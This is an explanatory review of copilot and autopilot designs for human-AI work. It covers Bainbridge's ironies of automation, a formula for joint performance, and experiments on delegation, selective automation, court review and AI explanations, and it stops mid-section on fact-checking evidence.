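# Copilot and autopilot designs for AI: does demanding justification improve joint human-AI performance?

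## Copilot and autopilot designs, and how joint performance is measured

Copilot and autopilot designs are two ways of dividing a task between a person and an AI system. In a copilot design, the AI helps while the person does part of the task and makes the decisions. In an autopilot design, the AI does the task, and the person supervises it, approves the result or only receives it. Engineers argued over the same choice for cockpits and chemical plants long before generative AI.

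In a copilot version of tax software, for example, the taxpayer fills in the form while the program suggests deductions and flags doubtful figures. In an autopilot version, the program reads the receipts and bank statements and completes the return for the taxpayer to sign.

Many advocates of copilots also want a justification demand, a step that requires the machine, the user or both to give reasons before a decision takes effect. The tax program might have to show the rule and the receipt behind each deduction, or the taxpayer might have to type why the home office qualifies before the return can go out. In a dialectic interface, the two exchange reasons. For example, the program objects that the office also holds a guest bed, and the taxpayer has to answer. Each of these designs adds friction, meaning any step that takes the user time or effort before they can proceed. Whether the added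 friction improves decisions is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as a better decision.

### The argument for copilots

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of what goes wrong with autopilots in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

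People are bad at both monitoring and taking over. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Skills also decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone monitoring an automated plant who must suddenly step in has no such picture. Yet a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

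Bainbridge's hardest point is that a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is deciding well. Nobody can verify in real time a decision that weighs more variables, faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if human judgement was too weak for the job to begin with. Some plants tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A text box that asks a user for reasons is a later version of the log and can fail in the same way.

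Forty years later, the Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz (2023) applied the argument to generative AI in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. They defended the co-pilot metaphor by arguing that "the co-pilot is not the pilot" and that the human directs the work, assigns and withdraws the machine's tasks, and makes the critical decisions. They drew four lessons from aviation. Three repeat Bainbridge's points about vigilance, takeover and lost skill, with newer examples. For example, on China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet. The other lesson is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without question, or to do nothing unless the machine prompts them.

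Sellen and Horvitz also noted that when a complex automated system fails, the people around it tend to be blamed, even if the design was poor. A person who approves an autopilot's decisions can therefore be held responsible for decisions they had no real way to check. One remedy they suggested is to have the machine monitor the person instead, as a spelling checker does.

These arguments rely on an analogy that fits some tasks better than others. A pilot may have seconds to recover an aircraft, while a taxpayer can spend an evening checking a finished return, and Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. She also wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone, and gets no practice in thinking. A copilot that recommends an answer may therefore share some of the autopilot's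 faults.

### The argument for autopilots

A person who can overrule a machine that is better at the task will sometimes do so when the machine is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects findings of this kind. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found that people discounted the AI when it was right, and Yu and colleagues found that AI assistance unpredictably helped some readers and made others worse.

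The other drawback is delay. Some failures unfold within seconds, and Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle those. She also described an experiment by Ephrath in which computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Requiring reasons from the computer also limits how it can work. If a person is to follow the details of its decisions, she wrote, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even where better methods exist.

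In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz acknowledge that human oversight does not always lead to better outcomes and that machines may be more accurate at predictive or diagnostic tasks. They keep the human in charge partly to make clear who is accountable. The published version, unlike the preprint, also allows that people may prefer automation without detailed oversight when the stakes are low and the system's behaviour is well understood.

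### A measure of joint performance

One side points to AI errors that inattentive people miss, and the other to correct AI answers that people override. A fair comparison has to count both. Joint performance means how well the person and the AI do together on the task across all cases, including those where the AI is right.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the team's accuracy in the cases where the AI is right, and *w* the team's accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. Joint performance *J* is then:

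J = a·r + (1 − a)·w

Every case falls into one of four cells:

| | Team ends up right | Team ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | a·r | a·(1 − r), underreliance |
| AI wrong | (1 − a)·w | (1 − a)·(1 − w), overreliance |

Overreliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. The labels in the table are exact only when there are two possible answers. With more options, the bottom right cell also includes cases where a person rejected the AI's wrong answer but picked a different wrong one.

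An autopilot whose output nobody changes has r = 1 and w = 0, so J = a. Subtracting *a* from both sides of the formula gives the margin by which a copilot design beats that autopilot:

J − a = (1 − a)·w − a·(1 − r)

This is the share of cases in which the person corrects an AI error, minus the share in which the person changes a correct AI answer to a wrong one.

A team's accuracy depends on which of the AI's answers people follow, not only on how many. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three. If people follow it in two thirds of cases, the team's accuracy can be anything from 33.3 percent, when every answer they reject is correct, to 100 percent, when every answer they reject is wrong.

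Accuracy can also rise without any gain in judgement. Suppose a person with accuracy *h* follows the AI in a random fraction *p* of cases and otherwise decides independently of it. Then r = p + (1 − p)·h and w = (1 − p)·h, and the formula reduces to:

J = p·a + (1 − p)·h

If the AI performs better than the person, *J* rises with *p*, even though the person has not learned to tell good advice from bad and catches fewer of the AI's errors. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (2023) warns of this problem and urges researchers to report effects on reliance alongside effects on accuracy. Under blind following, *J* is a weighted average of *a* and *h*, so it can never exceed both. Synergy, meaning joint performance better than that of either the person or the AI alone, therefore requires the person to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

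Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish reliance from decision quality. They compare participants with an ideal rational decision-maker facing the same task, and split the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell when to follow it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the same distinction and work out when a human-AI team can outperform both the human and the AI alone.

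Experimenters often report only part of the table. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. The raw rates also don't show how people arrived at their answers. Someone who would have made the same mistake unaided counts as overreliant under the usual definition, although the AI didn't change their answer. To detect this, 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to decide first, then showed them the advice and let them revise.

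The condition under which friction pays follows directly. Suppose an added step, such as a required reason, raises *w* by Δw and lowers *r* by Δr. Joint performance improves only if:

(1 − a)·Δw > a·Δr

Equivalently, Δw/Δr must exceed a/(1 − a), the odds that the AI is right. If the AI is right nine times in ten, friction must add more than nine points to *w* for every point it takes from *r*. This gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate, and a step that cuts overreliance can still leave the team worse off. If the step makes people better at telling good advice from bad, so that *w* rises and *r* does not fall, it improves joint performance at any level of AI accuracy below 100%.

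The formula leaves out the time the user spends on every case, including the many where accepting the AI's answer immediately would have been correct. It also gives all errors the same weight. If missing an AI error is *k* times as harmful as spoiling a correct answer, the threshold drops to a/(k·(1 − a)), so friction that seems wasteful for film recommendations may be worthwhile for chemotherapy doses. *J* measures performance with the AI present, so a separate test is needed to show whether people keep their skills without it, such as the ones researchers have run with AI tutors.

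### What the experiments show on average

The broadest evidence on joint performance before the spread of generative AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis. The researchers searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, providing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They measured these effects using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

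People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have given better results on the measured outcome.

The average covers very different situations. When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced synergy (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two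 together 90 percent. In terms of the formula, participants in the hotel task spoiled four more AI answers per hundred than they corrected. Participants in the bird task corrected 17 more than they spoiled, so they fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred birds. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This fits the numbers, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

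Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as producing open-ended content, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and was not distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work more often contains routine parts, like boilerplate text, that a person can leave to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to tell whether that works better.

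Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference. They suggested that researchers put less effort into both.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, contests that reading. It reanalyzes the same 74 papers, recording what participants had a chance to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told which answers were correct. Only ten studies had conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the right answer, usually after every trial.

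Feedback seemed to change the effect of explanations. When people got explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its 95 percent credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The difference between the two conditions was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Where the AI gave no explanation, the researchers found no sign that feedback mattered. They think explanations help mainly people who can learn, over repeated cases, when to believe the AI. For example, a taxpayer who reads why the tax program allowed a deduction, but never hears whether the tax office agreed, doesn't learn when to doubt the program.

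The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate for combining explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other feature of those studies could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback. They also note that feedback helps little when it is late or noisy, as it is in much professional work.

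Only two of the 370 effect sizes in the meta-analysis were coded as involving a system that carried out its own solution unless the participant vetoed it. The meta-analysis therefore compares advice-giving copilots with an AI that nobody supervises, and has almost no evidence on the supervised autopilot that Bainbridge criticised.

Most of those experiments predate the current generation of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found the same overall pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans audited only 30 papers at each step, so the finer breakdowns should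 be read with caution.

This time explanations were associated with larger gains, but Vaccaro and colleagues report this only for the comparison with people working alone. Explanations could produce the same result merely by persuading people to follow a stronger AI more often. Giving the person and the AI different parts of the task was associated with better results against both baselines.

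## Doing the task with the user or for the user: direct comparisons

Experiments that vary the machine's share of the same task test the two designs more directly than averages across unrelated studies do. In an early example, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 airline pilots each used one of three versions of a planning tool to replan flights already in the air, for example because of bad weather ahead. In the first version, the pilot sketched a new route and the computer worked out its consequences, such as fuel use. The second could also search for a route that met constraints the pilot set, such as a limit on turbulence. The third also proposed a route by itself as soon as it detected a problem. All three left the final decision to the pilot.

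A planning program works from an incomplete model of the world, so it sometimes proposes a poor route in a situation its designers didn't foresee. In those cases, pilots who received the automatic proposal were more likely to choose the poor route than pilots who had to sketch their own. Recordings of the pilots thinking aloud suggested that an early proposal affected how they explored the alternatives. Some pilots accepted the poor route even though they had the authority to reject it and the expertise to see what was wrong with it. This finding covers only overreliance, so it doesn't show which version is best across all flights.

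### Spreadsheets and web pages

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and for Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. AutoCopilot took a typed request and tried to carry out the whole task, so it was an autopilot design despite its name. GuidedCopilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons and automated only trivial steps, such as sorting a column. The user chose when to run those steps and could first correct the details GuidedCopilot extracted from the request.

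Twenty people tried both assistants. About half used spreadsheets often, and none had used Figma. One spreadsheet task was to find the five best-selling products and chart their sales by region. One Figma task was to design a web page with a login section and a product display.

Nobody fully completed the tasks in either program with AutoCopilot. With GuidedCopilot, 11 of the 20 participants completed all the spreadsheet tasks and six completed all the Figma tasks. On average, participants completed 35 percent of the spreadsheet work with AutoCopilot and 88.5 percent with GuidedCopilot. In Figma, the figures were 20 and 55 percent. The researchers also scored whether participants used the right functions in the part they completed. In the spreadsheet, this accuracy was 12 percent with AutoCopilot and 82 percent with GuidedCopilot.

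The questionnaire covered usefulness, control and learning but not workload, so the closest measure of workload is how often people used trial and error. They made 192 such attempts with AutoCopilot and 89 with GuidedCopilot. About three quarters of the attempts with AutoCopilot involved undoing something it had done wrong, and six participants gave up on it. Most people felt more in control with GuidedCopilot (18 of 20 in the spreadsheet, 16 in Figma), and 16 felt that it helped them learn the steps, although the researchers did not test what they had learned. The six participants who preferred AutoCopilot were mostly men who worked in computer science, and they were happy to fix a rough template if it saved them from building one.

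The comparison is lopsided because AutoCopilot was so weak. It matched each request to a limited set of functions the researchers had written in advance, and a request with several parts could trigger the wrong one. For example, it coloured an entire sheet when the user wanted to highlight only the values above 40 in one column. The researchers accepted such failures because commercial assistants of the time made similar mistakes. But when the AI's accuracy *a* is close to zero, a person has few correct answers to make worse, so almost any design that lets a competent person do the work will do better. The study shows that people need a way to carry on when automation fails, but not which design is better when automation usually works.

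### Steering a wire through an artery

Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, tested several designs between full manual control and full autonomy. The task came from a stroke treatment in which a doctor threads a wire through the arteries to reach a blood clot in the brain. Ten specialists in such procedures, one radiology resident and two medical students steered a wire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries, guided by live X-ray images. They had four minutes to get from the arch of the aorta to one of two arteries in the neck.

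| Mode | Who moves the wire | Success rate | Median usability score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person, by hand | 100% | not rated |
| Direct robot control | Person, through a robot | 95% | 75 |
| AI advice | Person, with the AI's suggested movements on screen | 92–97% | 57.5 |
| AI translation | AI pushes and pulls, person rotates | 38% | 50 |
| AI rotation | AI rotates, person pushes and pulls | 92–97% | 72.5 |
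| Delegation of a fixed section | AI in one set stretch, person elsewhere | 92% | 77.5 (both delegation modes together) |
| Delegation at will | AI whenever the person holds down a button | 97% | see above |
| Full autonomy | AI | 23% | not rated |

The researchers trained the AI entirely in simulation, where it succeeded 81 percent of the time. In the physical model it succeeded only 23 percent of the time, yet most of the modes that combined it with a person succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Fischer and colleagues take this as a sign that collaboration can make an imperfect AI usable. That is fair, but the AI didn't improve the clinicians' performance, since none of the shared modes differed significantly from direct robot control in speed or wrong turns. Working by hand was much faster, with a median of 29 seconds, compared with 64 for direct robot control and 72 for delegation.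 Participants always did the manual runs last, so practice may account for part of the difference.

The results depended heavily on how the clinician and the AI divided the work. Rotating the wire and pushing it forward are closely linked. When the AI pushed, it could advance the wire before the clinician had finished turning the tip, and it sometimes trapped the wire in the wrong artery. When the AI rotated the wire, the clinician could wait until the tip pointed the right way before pushing. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI had different parts of the task. In this experiment, that division worked only when the clinician controlled the push, which committed the wire to a branch.

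The advice mode left every movement to the clinician, and four of the 11 clinicians surveyed ranked it last. The AI tends to make many small movements back and forth before it advances, and the display showed each one as a recommendation. Participants could not see what these movements were meant to achieve. They found the suggestions confusing and hard to follow while watching the X-ray, and several seemed to stop relying on them.

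Average workload ratings were lowest for the two delegation modes and highest for AI translation, but no pairwise difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Eight of the 11 clinicians liked manual control best. Two put delegation first and one put it last. In comments, participants particularly valued choosing when to delegate. Some handed over easy stretches to save time, or difficult ones after their own attempts had failed, and took back control when the AI entered the wrong artery. The mode that allowed this also had the highest success rate of any robotic mode, but each participant made only six runs across the two delegation modes, so its lead over direct robot control amounts to about one run.

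### Selective automation

In delegation at will, the person decides from moment to moment whether the AI should have control. In selective automation, a fixed rule determines which cases the AI decides alone and which it sends to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) derives the best rule for yes-or-no judgements and tests it on fact-checking.

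Suppose an AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true, and these probabilities are calibrated, so that 70 percent of the statements rated 0.7 really are true. If the AI decides alone, it will call a statement true when *x* is above 0.5 and false when *x* is below 0.5. Its chance of being right is whichever is larger, *x* or 1 − *x*. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who see *x* and then make their own decision. The best achievable accuracy for a statement with that rating is then:

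W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

The rule is to automate when V(x) is lower than the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, and to ask a person otherwise. If people used the AI's rating perfectly, V(x) would never fall below that value, because they could always copy the AI when they had nothing to add. Automation therefore helps only where people fail to follow the AI when they should.

The designer also has to decide whether to show people the AI's exact probability for each case they receive, a vaguer signal such as "likely true", or nothing. A vaguer signal lumps different probabilities together. For example, people might see 0.5 for two statements that the AI rated 0.4 and 0.6. Their accuracy on both would then be V(0.5), whereas showing the exact probabilities would give the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If V is convex (its curve bends upwards, like a U), that average is at least as high as V(0.5),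 so it is best to show the exact probability.

This reasoning assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or on the wording on the screen. If this assumption holds, researchers can estimate V once, from people who see the AI's probability for every statement, and then calculate how any other design would perform.

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 American adults each judge whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each was true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. When the AI was completely unsure (*x* = 0.5), they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the AI alone. But when the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69,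 they were less accurate than the AI alone. The best design was therefore to automate those statements and give people the rest, a little under half of the total. Because participants' accuracy (V) was an approximately convex function of the AI's probability, it was also best to show them the exact probability.

In September 2024, the researchers tested this design and four others on new participants. The AI alone was right 73.3 percent of the time.

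| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

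In the ordinary copilot design, people saw the AI's probability and decided every case, and they did slightly worse than the AI alone. Selective automation beat both the AI alone and unaided people, so it achieved synergy. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, because nobody had to look at the automated statements.

But people and the AI hardly worked together on any individual statement. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they received raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was unsure about these cases, so its probabilities gave people little information. Nearly all of the gain came from assigning each statement to whichever was better at it.

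People did worse than the AI on the confident cases mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. Of the statements participants rated definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would add only 0.1. An earlier study that Agarwal co-wrote found the reverse among professional radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. Interfaces that aim to correct how people use advice may therefore need to work differently for amateurs and experts.

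Another way to use human judgement is to ask people for their own assessment first and let a computer combine it with the AI's. The researchers did not test this design, partly because people might exaggerate if they knew that a computer would weigh their answer. In their calculations, the best statistical combination they could find of participants' stated probabilities and the AI's was right 75.3 percent of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more often than selective automation. The gain was small because people's own decisions were already about as accurate as the combination when the AI was unsure, and the AI's answer alone was about as accurate when it was confident.

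Participants gave those probabilities after seeing the AI's, so the calculation doesn't directly test asking them first. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 0.5. But seeing the AI's probability did little to reduce the quality of their own information overall, so asking them first would probably not have changed the result much. The calculation also measures only how useful people's answers are to a computer, not whether having to commit to an answer makes someone reason better.

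The August 2026 revision estimates how a stronger AI would change the design. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search judged about 86.4 percent of a sample of the same statements correctly. The rule would still send 13.9 percent of them to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points over full automation. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities in 2024, and people might respond differently to an AI they know is better. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes also come from errors or ambiguities in the answer key. Of the 20 that the researchers checked, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

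Some coding agents now use a version of selective automation to approve their own actions, but a mistaken approval can do much more harm than one misjudged statement.

### Reviewing court default judgments

Selective automation may not always be best. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a task in which having people review cases seems to have helped even where the AI was already accurate. A court issues a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking whether a debt collector's request meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 granted requests and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

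Their assistant, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, recommends whether a case satisfies each requirement. It first extracts relevant quotes and tables from the case files, and a program confirms that each one appears there. The model then writes its recommendation from the confirmed passages, and the reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted. For example, if the assistant concludes that a debtor's last payment was in December 2022, the reviewer sees the sentence in the complaint that gives the date.

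The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students assisted by the AI were right more often than unassisted students, by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the seven requirements, and took 26 percent less time. They also beat the AI alone on six of the seven. For example, on whether the files supported the debtor's stated address, assisted students were right 92 percent of the time, the AI alone 89 percent and unassisted students 85 percent. The AI alone did best on whether the amount requested matched the original complaint.

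Assisted reviewers scored only slightly higher than the AI alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a simple average over the seven requirements, assisted reviewers scored about 94 percent, the AI alone about 93 percent and unassisted reviewers about 88 percent. The correct answers were majority votes among three law students, who disagreed in about one case in ten on some requirements, so different annotators could have reversed the one-point lead.

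The result is still notable because assisted reviewers fixed about one more error per hundred decisions than they introduced, even though such an accurate AI left few errors to fix. The fact-checkers who saw the AI's probability and decided every case introduced about one more error per hundred decisions than they fixed, although GPT-4o had left them far more errors to find.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the court reviewers could check the AI more easily. The fact-checkers saw only a number, so to find out whether 0.8 was too high for a particular statement, they had to research the statement themselves, which was the whole task. The court reviewers saw the passage each recommendation relied on, and reading a highlighted sentence takes much less time than searching an average case file of 55 pages. Someone who can check a recommendation quickly has less reason to reject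 a correct one on a hunch and is more likely to notice a wrong one.

The results for individual requirements fit this explanation. Assistance reduced errors by 47 to 62 percent and time by about 30 percent on three requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact: the date of the last payment, the balance owed and the debtor's address. The time savings were smaller and not statistically significant for two other requirements. The evidence for one is easy to find, and the other, tracing who had owned the debt, takes more reasoning. But assisted reviewers received the recommendation and the quotes together, so comparing them with unassisted reviewers can't show how much the quotes contributed.

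Several other differences could also matter. The law students had much more training for their task than the fact-checkers, who practised on five statements. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after each statement but got no explanations from the AI, and Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback matters without explanations. The court study also didn't test selective automation, in which reviewers would see only the doubtful requirements. This might have been just as accurate and saved more time, although judges might not accept a ruling that nobody had checked.

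### When experts choose to delegate

To automate selectively, a designer must first measure how well people and the AI do on each kind of case. Without those measurements, people have to decide from experience when the AI can act alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how experts do this at trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked teammates from 16 AI agents.

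In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question whose clues got easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and could not answer that question again. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. An unmuted AI could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer.

The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted up to 30 percent more on topics where the AIs were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them play on literature and military history. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout. Together they achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily and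 lost points its AI teammates could have won.

However, only 9 percent of muting decisions came at the best moment. Teams acted too late in 73 percent of cases, when the AI might already have lost them points, and too early in 18 percent, by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game. The clinicians who delegated at will also seem to have reacted to errors, since they often switched the AI off near, or just inside, an artery it should have avoided. People who judge an AI by its recent record will usually let it make some mistakes before they intervene, which is more serious in an artery, where a mistake could injure a patient, than in a trivia game.

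In the other part of the game, teams first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. The teams' own answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and those of a randomly chosen AI teammate 59.4 percent, but the final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have reached only 77.6 percent. This is clear synergy, but the conditions favoured it. The question writers had deliberately combined things that are hard for people with things that are hard for AI, and each team could compare two AIs.

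With experience, teams got better at choosing between the AIs. When the two disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27 percent of the time in early play and 75 percent later. But agreement could mislead them. When one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time.

The AIs' confidence scores were almost useless for settling disagreements. Teams were right 52.3 percent of the time when they used the scores to decide. The agents came from different builders, so a score of 90 percent from one did not mean the same as 90 percent from another. A rule that automated every answer above a certain confidence would have failed for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by checking GPT-4o's raw scores against statements whose truth they already knew, then replacing each score with the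 share of statements with that score that were true.

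## AI that gives reasons for its advice

The simplest way to demand justification is to require the AI to explain a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Supporters expect users to accept good reasons and reject bad ones, which would raise *w* in the formula for joint performance without lowering *r*. Early experiments seemed to support them, because people who saw explanations made better decisions.

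Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these gains had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. People could have achieved such gains by following the AI blindly, so the researchers used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Following this AI blindly would not change accuracy, so any improvement had to come from following it in the right cases.

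Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words that pointed to a positive or negative verdict for reviews, and a short written argument for logic questions. One version explained only the AI's answer, another also explained its second choice, and a third did so only when the AI was unsure.

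Participants and the AI performed better together than either did alone, but the explanations did not increase this benefit. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so any gain from accepting more correct answers came with a loss from accepting more incorrect ones.

The review task suggests why. If the program highlights "delicious", the reader learns which word counted towards a positive verdict. But the reader still has to read the review to find out whether the reviewer was being sarcastic, and reading the review is the whole task. The explanation makes the AI's answer seem better supported without making it easier to check.

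### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argued that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit, and that many explanations in earlier experiments weren't worth the effort. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

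Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the user. If they accept the AI's answer unchecked, they will be right with probability *a*. If they verify it, they will be right with the higher probability *q*. Without an explanation, the only way to verify the answer is to do the task, which costs *t* in effort. With an explanation, they can check the explanation instead, at a cost of *c*. In this simplified version of the theory, the explanation changes what the user does only if:

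c < (q − a)·b < t

An explanation reduces overreliance when the user's gain from verifying the answer is larger than *c*, the effort of checking the explanation, but smaller than *t*, the effort of doing the task. If the gain is larger than *t*, the task is so easy or so important that the user would have done it anyway. If the gain is smaller than *c*, the user accepts the answer without reading the explanation closely.

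In the experiments, a simulated AI told participants which exit of a maze they could reach, and in some conditions it also drew its route. Participants who saw only the answer had to trace a path themselves to verify it, while those who saw the route could check whether it crossed a wall. Someone unwilling to spend a minute tracing a path to avoid a possible mistake might still spend five seconds following a line.

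The results of five experiments with 731 participants fitted the theory. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where they saved the most work, but made little difference in easy ones. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to check and on how much participants could earn for being right.

A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything needed to test the answer. If a tax program justifies a deduction by showing the receipt and the rule, the taxpayer can compare the two in a few seconds. If the justification is that people in similar jobs usually claim the deduction, the taxpayer has a reason but nothing to check it against. The court reviewers who worked from highlighted passages had something they could check. Bansal's participants had explanations closer to the second kind, at least for the reviews.

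### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

Language models easily produce explanations that are pleasant to read, and many search tools now show both an explanation and the documents behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied whether people use the explanations or the documents. They had 208 crowdworkers each assess eight claims from professional fact-checking websites such as Snopes and Full Fact. A medium-sized language model had predicted from two documents whether each claim was true. The screen showed the prediction and the model's certainty as a percentage.

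The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first saw the prediction and the percentage restated in words, with no real explanation. The second saw an explanation of the prediction that summarised or cited the documents. The third saw an explanation of the model's certainty, such as that two passages contradicted each other and this made the model less certain. Everyone could open the two documents with a click. Within each group, the model's correctness and certainty varied.

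Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information on the screen. This held whether the model was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and whether or not they had an explanation. But participants with an explanation used the documents less often, and went back to them when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the documents.

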